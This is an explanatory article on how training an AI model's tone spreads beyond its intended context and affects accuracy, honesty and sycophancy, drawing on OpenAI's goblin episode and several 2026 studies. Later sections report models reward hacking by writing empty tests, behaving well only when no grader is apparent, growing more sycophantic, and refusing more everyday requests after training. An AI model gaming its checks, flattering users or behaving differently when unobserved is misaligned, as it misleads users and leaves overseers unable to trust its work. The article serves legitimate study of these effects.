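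SFT on correct solutions that another model had rewritten in each persona's style reached a persona consistency of 3.31, but average accuracy on MATH500 fell to 37.4%. PerMix-RLVR avoids that loss and needs no rewritten examples. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and most of the personas are occupations or levels of education, not tones.

### Getting a different tone back

Removing a prompt restores the old tone in the next conversation, but undoing training means going back to earlier weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Maiya and colleagues' method makes training easier to undo because it stores the persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can leave out. Users can only ask the model to change its tone.

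Training may make those requests less effective. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions to train models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. As training continued, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side, even when explicitly prompted to. This happened with SFT, DPO and RL from preferences. In most failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognize such answers restored much of its ability to follow the prompt and mostly preserved its new default.

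The experiment concerned values, and the training was deliberately one-sided. But Dierking and colleagues treat resistance to instructions as a loss, whereas Maiya and colleagues count it as a strength. If tone works similarly, a developer could train a warm default and also train the model to recognize blunt and neutral responses, so that users could still ask for them.

### When to use each

Prompting is a better choice than training when users want different tones, when conversations are short, when a tone is needed for only one conversation, or when the developer is still deciding how the model should sound. A prompt takes little effort to try, and mistakes are easy to undo.

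Training becomes more attractive when a product has one settled tone, conversations run long, or users have a reason to break the persona. For example, a language tutor may need to stay patient with a hostile teenager. Training can also save money at scale. Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens of training data per persona and model. A 2,000-token profile in the prompt would add up to the same amount of text after 7,000 conversations. Training on a token costs several times as much as reading it, and producing the data costs extra, but a popular product would still reach the break-even point quickly.

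For a product that offers several tones, training the model to follow prompts about tone makes more sense than training in any one of them. The developer should then test each tone with its prompt removed, to check that it hasn't spread to the default. If RLVR comes later, including varied personas in the RLVR prompts is an easy precaution.

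## How a rewarded style spreads to other conversations

Frequent mentions of goblins were the most visible part of Nerdy's style to spread beyond the preset, appearing in conversations where nobody had selected Nerdy. The company's unusually detailed account shows how a reward for one optional tone can change a model's default tone.

### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" 52%. The model used the words in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and the company did not find the increase alarming.

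Mentions of goblins became harder to ignore with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, some users complained online of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

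The Nerdy prompt explains part of this. It told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the world's strangeness, although the published portion doesn't mention creatures. But a third of the creature mentions came from conversations without the prompt.

### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses the model had written during RL. For each task, it compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses that did not. Comparing responses to the same task controls for differences between tasks. For example, responses to a fairy tale request may both mention more creatures and score higher than responses to a tax question, even if the grader does not reward mentions of creatures.

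Suppose the model writes six responses to one question. The two that mention a goblin score 0.8 and 0.7 on some reward signal, and the other four average 0.6, so the goblin responses have an advantage of 0.15. Repeating the comparison for every task and signal shows which signals favor the word "goblin".

The signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, but OpenAI doesn't say how much higher.

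The audit also can't show whether the grader gave higher scores for the word "goblin" itself or for the playfulness of the responses that tended to contain it. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again. The result would matter to anyone trying to repair the reward, but the distinction has less effect on what the model learns, since RL reinforces everything in a high-scoring response.

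### How a small preference becomes a habit

Such a preference could have a large effect. Under the formula for the best achievable model, if responses with a goblin earn 0.5 more reward than responses without one and β is 0.1, the odds of a goblin appearing increase by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148.

Suppose the model mentions a goblin in 2% of its responses before training. The odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 148 gives about 3.03, which corresponds to a share of 75%. All these numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the size of the preference:

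| Extra reward for a goblin | Odds multiply by | Share of responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

The calculation assumes that a goblin earns the same bonus everywhere, but the audit found no advantage in about a quarter of the datasets. It also treats 0.5 as the difference in the total reward. If the Nerdy signal had a weight of 0.2, it would have to favor goblins by 2.5 points to produce that difference.

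A real run also doesn't necessarily reach the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the effect of the objective itself from errors caused by limited data, an inflexible model or imperfect optimization. The rise from 2% to 75% comes from the objective, so more data would not prevent it. The errors could leave the share well below 75%, for example if training stops early, or push it higher. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

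The formula's biggest omission is the spread, because it treats every prompt separately. The Nerdy reward gave no bonus for mentioning goblins without the Nerdy prompt, so the ideal model would mention them in ordinary conversations exactly as often as before. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others.

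### The spread, the loop and the repairs

OpenAI tested for this spread by tracking how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same factor in both cases. For instance, if the rate with the prompt had risen from 2% to 20%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.1% to about 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave goblins rare for most users.

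A rewarded style can also spread through training data, because developers often reuse responses from RL as examples for SFT. If the reward favors playful responses and some of them mention goblins, those mentions become more common in the rollouts. When the developer uses some of those rollouts for SFT, the next model learns to mention goblins before its own RL begins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

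This loop helps explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though OpenAI never offered that model with the Nerdy preset. Its training had started before the company found the cause, and it used creature words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the increase came from reused data and how much from direct transfer during RL.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, which removed the prompt that produced most of the goblins, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Because this left the weights unchanged, OpenAI also changed the training. It removed the reward signal, which stops later RL from reinforcing the habit, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, which interrupts the loop. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex noticed that it mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the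 mentions. It later published a command that lets Codex users remove that instruction and bring the goblins back.

A word filter can find mentions of goblins, but no keyword identifies an overfamiliar tone, which is what users first complained about. As with the GPT-4o update, people noticed the change in the model's manner before OpenAI had a measurement for it.

### Spread from one topic to another

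When a trained trait spreads to conversations unlike those in training, researchers call it persona generalization. Much of this research began with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as SFT on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The controlled studies mostly use SFT because it lets researchers decide exactly which examples contain the trait.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied whether they could predict how far a trait will spread. They used SFT to train five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give either unsafe or sycophantic responses. They trained the unsafe models on questions about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other topics, including cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs. They trained the sycophantic models on legal or medical questions.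 A model judge decided whether each response showed the trait.

The rate on the training topic turned out to predict the rate on a new topic through a simple formula:

z(new topic) ≈ a + b × z(training topic)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope b describes how strongly the rates on the two topics rise together. With invented values of −0.5 for a and 0.8 for b, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions does so on 31% of repair questions. The repair rate rises to 62% when the medical rate is 84%, and to 86% when it is 98%.

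For each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, results from all five models and many training settings lay close to a single line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along that line, so these settings reduced the trait's spread to the other topic mainly by making the model learn less of it on the training topic too. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights made little difference.

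The slope for unsafe advice did depend on which layers the researchers trained. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in some runs they trained only three consecutive ones. The slope from medical questions to repair questions was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of topics. With the invented intercept of −0.5, lowering the slope from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the repair rate from 86% to 62% in a model that gives unsafe advice on 98% of medical questions. It would make no difference at a medical rate of 50%, so the method only helps once a model has learned the trait well.

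However, models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic, whichever layers the researchers trained. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to confine a tone to one subject, because sycophancy is the closer to a tone of the two traits in the study. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice.

The line also predicts sycophancy better than unsafe advice. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² (1 for perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer would also have to measure some models on both topics before fitting a line.

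### Spread from one prompt to another

The goblins spread between prompts as well as topics. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its responses under every prompt, plus local personas that depend on the prompt. If so, training under a prompt that mostly brings out the default persona should change the model's responses under every prompt, while the effect should be narrower if the training prompt brings out a very different persona.

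The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of behavior and system prompt, using 15 prompts and producing 120 copies in all. They then measured how much more often each copy showed the behavior under its training prompt than under other prompts. A large gap means that the behavior spread little to other prompts.

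Before training, they also used a form of persona vector to measure how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. More distant prompts tended to produce larger gaps, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The correlation varied between behaviors, so a developer can use the distance to help compare prompts, but not to predict how much a rewarded style will spread to other conversations.

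Goblin mentions spread more readily from "You are a helpful assistant" than from many of the other training prompts. After goblin training under it, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with others. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the gap was 61.9 percentage points. This larger gap does not necessarily conflict with the spread OpenAI reported from its Nerdy prompt, which also described a playful mentor. OpenAI reported relative increases, and a rare word can become ten times as common outside a preset while the gap in percentage points keeps growing. OpenAI's training also differed, since it used RL and then reused the data.

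Earlier training also affected the spread. When a model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the sycophancy it later learned under other prompts spread more widely, and the average gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. In another experiment, the researchers first used ordinary web text to train the model to respond under Playful Mentor as it would by default. This brought the prompt closer to the default persona, and the gap for sycophancy fell from 26.0 points to 5.6, while the gap for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. These interventions are stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the correlations, because the researchers changed the distance and the spread changed with it.

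In SFT, penalizing Qwen for changing its responses under the default prompt cut its goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. Mixing the original model's default responses into the training data limited the spread about as well.

In another experiment, the researchers used RL (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The system prompt was about programming, and the model could fool the grader by writing its own empty test.

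| | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, prompt that forbids it | Correct solutions, training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty on changes to the default | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

After learning to cheat under one prompt, the model cheated just as often under a prompt that prohibited it. The penalty on changes to the default removed the cheating and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. But it removed the cheating even under the training prompt, and a similar effect would be a drawback for a preset, because the developer wants to keep the preset's style. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to discover the cheat. No one has tested whether it would have kept the Nerdy preset's wit while stopping its mentions of goblins from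 spreading.

### A different persona for each context

The opposing view is that heavy RL makes a model behave differently in different contexts. In Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model is like an actor who learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In *RL creates split personas* (2026), Betley accepts this but argues that later RL also teaches the model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in the current context.

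His argument concerns cheating more than tone. Suppose an RL task rewards a model for exploiting a loophole. The update has a general part, roughly "cheating is fine", and a conditional part, "cheating is fine in tasks like this". Other tasks reward honest behavior and cancel much of the general part, but little of the conditional part, because they look different from the task with the loophole. After enough RL, the model behaves well in conversation and cheats in complicated programming tasks. Further training in good character may not help, since it happens in contexts where the model already behaves well.

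A comment under *RL creates split personas* quotes an experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with a large, varied set of real reward hacks. The model then sought high rewards, even through harmful or deceptive actions. Where no reward or grading was apparent, it seemed well behaved, and it showed no sign of emergent misalignment.

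Bad behavior can also spread beyond a prompt meant to contain it. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds a prompt during training that calls for the bad behavior, so that the model associates the behavior with that prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant in which the training prompts contained an invented token for quarantine. After supervised fine-tuning on risky advice, similar prompts in ordinary words, such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", also made misaligned responses more common, even though they did not contain the token.

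Betley offers no new experiments and describes his view as "far from being proven". A rival explanation is that a heavily trained model has a single persona that tries to work out what the grader wants. He acknowledges that his account doesn't readily explain why models mention graders more often as RL continues. One test proposed in the discussion under the post is to use RL to train a model to write very simply whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then see whether its reasoning attributes the rule to a grader. If it did, that would favor the rival explanation.

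*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a short post from April 2026, casts doubt on whether the idea of personas still applies after strong RL. The post argues that weak RL may select among humanlike characters, but strong RL can make a model's reasoning hard for people to read, which selecting a different character would not explain.

The goblins are compatible with Betley's argument if other training can cancel the general part of an update. Training for ordinary conversation presumably rewards honesty and penalizes cheating. OpenAI mentions no reward that penalized harmless goblin metaphors, so the tic could spread with little opposition. On this reading, a rewarded style spreads to contexts where no other reward penalizes it and stays conditional elsewhere. That would also fit the programming experiment, where cheating spread to every system prompt the researchers tried, but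 every test was still a programming problem. No study has tested this directly by comparing how a tone spreads with and without a penalty in other contexts.

### Good traits can spread too

A developer may want a trait to spread. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an RL experiment at OpenAI designed to encourage this. The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the responses. In one example, a user planning an article asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real, and a good response plainly retracts the claim.

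They then ran RL with 5% of the usual training data replaced by these conversations. A baseline model had the same starting point and amount of compute but trained only on the usual data. On new conversations testing the traits, the model trained with the replacement data scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, sycophancy, health advice and more. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

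In a stricter test of the spread, all the conversations in the 5% concerned health, and the researchers evaluated the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly. On programming tasks that were impossible without cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding the cheat, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues were initially surprised that the effect spread so far.

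The improvements came from the reward, not just the conversations. With the original reward, seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. When the researchers kept the original multi-field conversations but graded the responses for general helpfulness and instruction following, none did. This suggests that, in training tone, what the grader rewards can matter more than what the conversations are about.

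Some of the evaluations probably measure the same tendencies as the training criteria, such as honesty, so calling them "new" may overstate how different they are. The average gain was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products, although the trained model still did better on 14 of them. The traits mainly concern what a model tells people and does for them, so the study doesn't show that a warm or dry tone would spread as widely.

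A system prompt that called for bad medical advice lowered the trained model's average score on five health evaluations by 0.119, less than half the baseline's drop of 0.251. A prompt that called for careful advice helped both models about equally. The trained model was also more resistant to later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had not been through RL at all, so ordinary RL might have provided the same protection.

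Caution spread along with the traits, and the trained model fully or partly refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. It still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. Many of the evaluation requests were risky, but refusals also rose in everyday chat, where there was less reason for caution, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

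## What warmer training does to accuracy and honesty

The three responses about bread dough at the start contained the same facts in different tones. But training a model to sound warmer may also change the content of its answers, which can affect its accuracy, honesty or sycophancy.

Accuracy means being right, and honesty means saying what one believes. Researchers usually treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that answers "Canberra" to a neutral question but tells this user "Sydney" is inaccurate, dishonest and sycophantic. If it tells everybody "Sydney", it is inaccurate but honest. A model that conceals a product recall because its system prompt tells it to protect sales is dishonest, but it isn't flattering the user. A model that calls a dull poem wonderful can be sycophantic without making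 an error that a factual test would catch.

### The Oxford warmth study

The best-known evidence comes from an Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026), which used SFT, not RL. The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, balanced across factual questions, technical help, advice, creative writing, refusals and other requests. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 responses to sound warmer while preserving the meaning and facts, and compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals.

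They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8B and 70B), Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used a score based on GPT-2, a small older model that estimates how likely a text is after different openings:

warmth = log P(text after "My friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

The full measure also uses openings such as "My mentor said" and "The examiner said". Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

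The researchers drew test questions with clear right answers from four collections. They took 500 each from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MedQA, whose medical exam questions they reworded as questions about a relative. Another 125 questions, about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, came from MASK. MASK is a test of honesty, but the researchers used it only to count wrong answers and did not check them against the model's beliefs. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

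The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for model and task.

In some of the wrong answers, a friendly manner replaces a correction. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small replied "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many believe he did. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, most models call the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one said it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

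Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user sounded sad ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Not all of that gap reflects sycophancy, because the warm models made more errors even when the user stated no belief. In that case the gap was 7.6 points, according to the same analysis in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). Warmth training therefore added about 3.4 points of error that depended on the user's stated belief.

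### From 7 points to "10 to 30"

According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, although the average increase on plain questions was about 7 points. The results for individual models explain most of the discrepancy. The table, from the 2025 version, shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
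|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The researchers tested five models on 18 versions of each question, giving 90 combinations. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in about a third of them, nearly all from Mistral-Small or Qwen2.5-32B. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate", which presents 30 as a maximum but turns percentage points into percent.

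The finding about sadness did not hold for every model in the table. With sad users, the gap was much larger for Qwen and both Llama models, but smaller for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o, the only commercial model of the five, lost the least accuracy on average. But its original version got only about 8% of plain questions wrong, so losing 4 points increased its errors by about half.

### Ruling out other causes

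Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks for this.

The warm models kept nearly all their general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, only Llama 3.1 8B declined much, from 63.8% to 55.2%. School mathematics scores changed by less than 3 points, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results make general damage a less likely cause. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem.

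Response length explained little of the effect. The warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer responses tended to be slightly more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative check was to train models to be colder. The researchers rewrote the same responses to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on them. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower, and the cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones. The comparison is slightly uneven for GPT-4o because the researchers had to lower the learning rate for its cold version to keep training stable, and a lower rate may do less damage to accuracy whatever the tone. But the two open models were trained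 with identical settings for both tones, and their cold versions were still more accurate.

The researchers also asked for warmth in a system prompt, without training. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than those from warmth training. In the 2025 version, a warm prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 82.6% to 78.5% on plain questions, and from 78.8% to 69.5% when the user stated a false belief. The same prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.1% to 82.5%.

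### Fine-tuning without a change of tone

The cold version also changed the style of the responses, so the study still lacked a comparison with fine-tuning on the same conversations in their original wording. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and used SFT to train three models of about 8 billion parameters each on either the original or the warmer responses. The table averages their results over the three models.

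| Test | Before SFT | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA (% correct) | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| MedQA (% correct) | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| MASK (% honest) | 50 | 46 | 55 |
| Empathy in counseling (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on the original wording reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm wording did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, and that the loss is wrongly attributed to warmth.

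This is a serious objection to any warmth study without a control, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations at twice the learning rate, though for one pass instead of two. General damage from such heavy training could hide a smaller effect of tone. They also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where a model has little room to soften an answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little loss on a multiple-choice test. They didn't add false beliefs to the questions, although warmth did the most damage in the Oxford study when questions included them. Their control data also differed from the warm data in more than tone, because the warm responses had been rewritten and the control responses were unedited logs from an older ChatGPT.

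Researchers could settle whether warmth itself did some of the harm by repeating the lighter Oxford training with responses rewritten in a neutral tone, then testing the models on open-ended questions with and without false beliefs. Until they do, the cold models remain the best evidence that warmth was partly responsible.

Shi and colleagues also question the GPT-2 score used to measure warmth. When people chose the more empathetic of two responses, the score matched their choice only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. Warmth and empathy aren't identical, and the Oxford team had separate human ratings, so this result casts more doubt on the score than on the team's conclusion.

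In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA stayed within 3 points of the original even with warm responses, which is consistent with mismatched data having caused much of the earlier loss. But the share of honest responses on MASK fell in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. This experiment had no version with unchanged tone, and MASK scores varied widely. In the larger experiment, Qwen's score had doubled from 31% to 63% after training on the original wording. The effect of warmth on honesty is therefore less certain than its effect on accuracy.

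### What carries over to RL

SFT does not penalize wrong answers to new questions, but a grader in RL can, so the effect of rewarding warmth depends on what else the developer rewards. If accuracy has enough weight, training can correct errors as they appear. If the grader scores only warmth, it may score a response higher for agreeing with a mistaken user than for correcting them, and RL would then reinforce the mistake directly. A reward for warmth could therefore do either less or more damage than the Oxford fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues say that other ways of producing warmth may have different effects.

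In a small RL test, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using the published code and data from PERM, the method that scores empathy from three points of view. The model's empathy score in counseling rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and its share of honest responses on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. Its scores on TruthfulQA and school mathematics didn't change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points.

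The reward already included a judge's opinion of each response's accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers, and its opinion evidently didn't protect factual recall. The evidence is weak, because it comes from one training run with no comparison run under a different reward, and 6 points on MASK amounts to seven or eight questions.

### Who supplies the reward

A more careful RL experiment suggests that the kind of simulated user who supplies the reward matters more than the reward's emphasis on feelings. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the RLVER setup, in which the reward is a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation. In RLVER's standard mix, 24.6% of the users privately want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, varying only that share, from zero to half.

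They then gave the models 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. A response counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault. A kind response that pointed out a fault did not count, so the measure separates endorsement from warmth.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training with an empathetic reward from a group with no validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. With the same reward, each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the group raised the rate by about 3 or 4 points, depending on the judge.

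RLVER seemed likely to teach a model to work out what each user wants to hear. In this experiment, it mostly made the model readier to side with everyone. Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to show this. The theory separates how well a judge tells two groups apart from how readily the judge says yes:

discrimination = z(endorsement when not at fault) − z(endorsement when at fault)

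readiness = average of the same two z values

As before, z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. The z values are 0.28 and −0.41, and discrimination is the difference between them, 0.69. If training raised the 34% to 47% and the model still distinguished the groups equally well, it would endorse about 73% of the posters who were not at fault. The trained models roughly followed this pattern. Their discrimination didn't fall, but their readiness to endorse rose for both groups. (The paper reports readiness with the opposite sign and calls it the criterion.)

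Part of the reason is that a user's opening message was a poor guide to their hidden goal. The model also rarely challenged anyone in the four conversations that GRPO compared for each user, so RL had few chances to reward candor toward the users who wanted it.

Training on mixes that included validation-seekers made the model endorse at-fault posters more often, and asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect. Endorsement rose by 11 points when the post ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" and by 13 points when it didn't. When the researchers instead told the model each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96% of the posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others.

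Most of the effect remained when a general rating of the conversation, from a judge that didn't know the user's goal, replaced the mood score. But that judge could still read the user's reactions, and its ratings closely followed the mood scores. Conventional tests didn't reveal the problem. On a standard sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original model, and their emotional-intelligence scores showed no pattern.

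The researchers also checked several published models. Kardia-R1, the empathetic model trained mostly with SFT, endorsed 64% of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, while the model it was built on endorsed 30%. Five of the six usable models showed some increase over the models they were built on. The published models differ from their starting points in many ways, so the controlled runs are stronger evidence.

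The trained models didn't become noticeably warmer than the original on one measure of emotional validation. The experiment therefore shows what a reward based on users' moods can teach, but it doesn't show how warmth by itself affects accuracy and honesty.

### Grok 4.1

Companies rarely publish measurements from before and after a change of personality, but xAI did. *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's announcement of a model released that November, says the company used large-scale RL to optimize the model's "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment," with reasoning models scoring the responses. In blind comparisons during a two-week trial, users preferred the new model to its predecessor 64.78% of the time.

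In one published example of the difference in tone, a user wrote that they missed their cat so much it hurt. The previous model offered condolences and asked for a favorite memory. Grok 4.1 wrote at greater length about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, and added "You gave them a good life, and they knew it". The sentence is kind, but the model had no information about how the cat had lived.

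xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the new model was also more sycophantic. In the test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for instance that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 gave sycophantic answers at a rate of 0.07. The rate for Grok 4.1 was 0.19 when it reasoned before responding and 0.23 when it didn't. Dishonesty on MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says otherwise, rose from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without. The increase in sycophancy is large. The test of honesty has 1,000 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of 3 points, though a difference of 6 is less likely to be an accident.

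Factual accuracy, however, improved on at least some tasks. xAI says that it trained Grok 4.1 to make fewer factual errors, and that the non-reasoning version made significantly fewer when it used web search to answer users' requests for information. A single update can therefore make a model more accurate on ordinary questions and also more willing to accept a user's wrong suggestion.

The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. That is plausible, but xAI doesn't say so in the model card, and the card's numbers can't establish it. In post-training, xAI combined SFT with RL from human feedback, checkable answers and model judges, and it hasn't published a version trained without the style reward. Human feedback alone could have increased sycophancy. xAI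 also trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and less sycophantic, and says both measures worked. Without them, the scores would presumably have been worse, so the rest of the training may have done more harm than the published increase shows.

### Later versions of Grok

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, shows much of the increase reversed. Where the table gives two numbers, they are for Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning, and for Grok 4.20 working as one agent or several.

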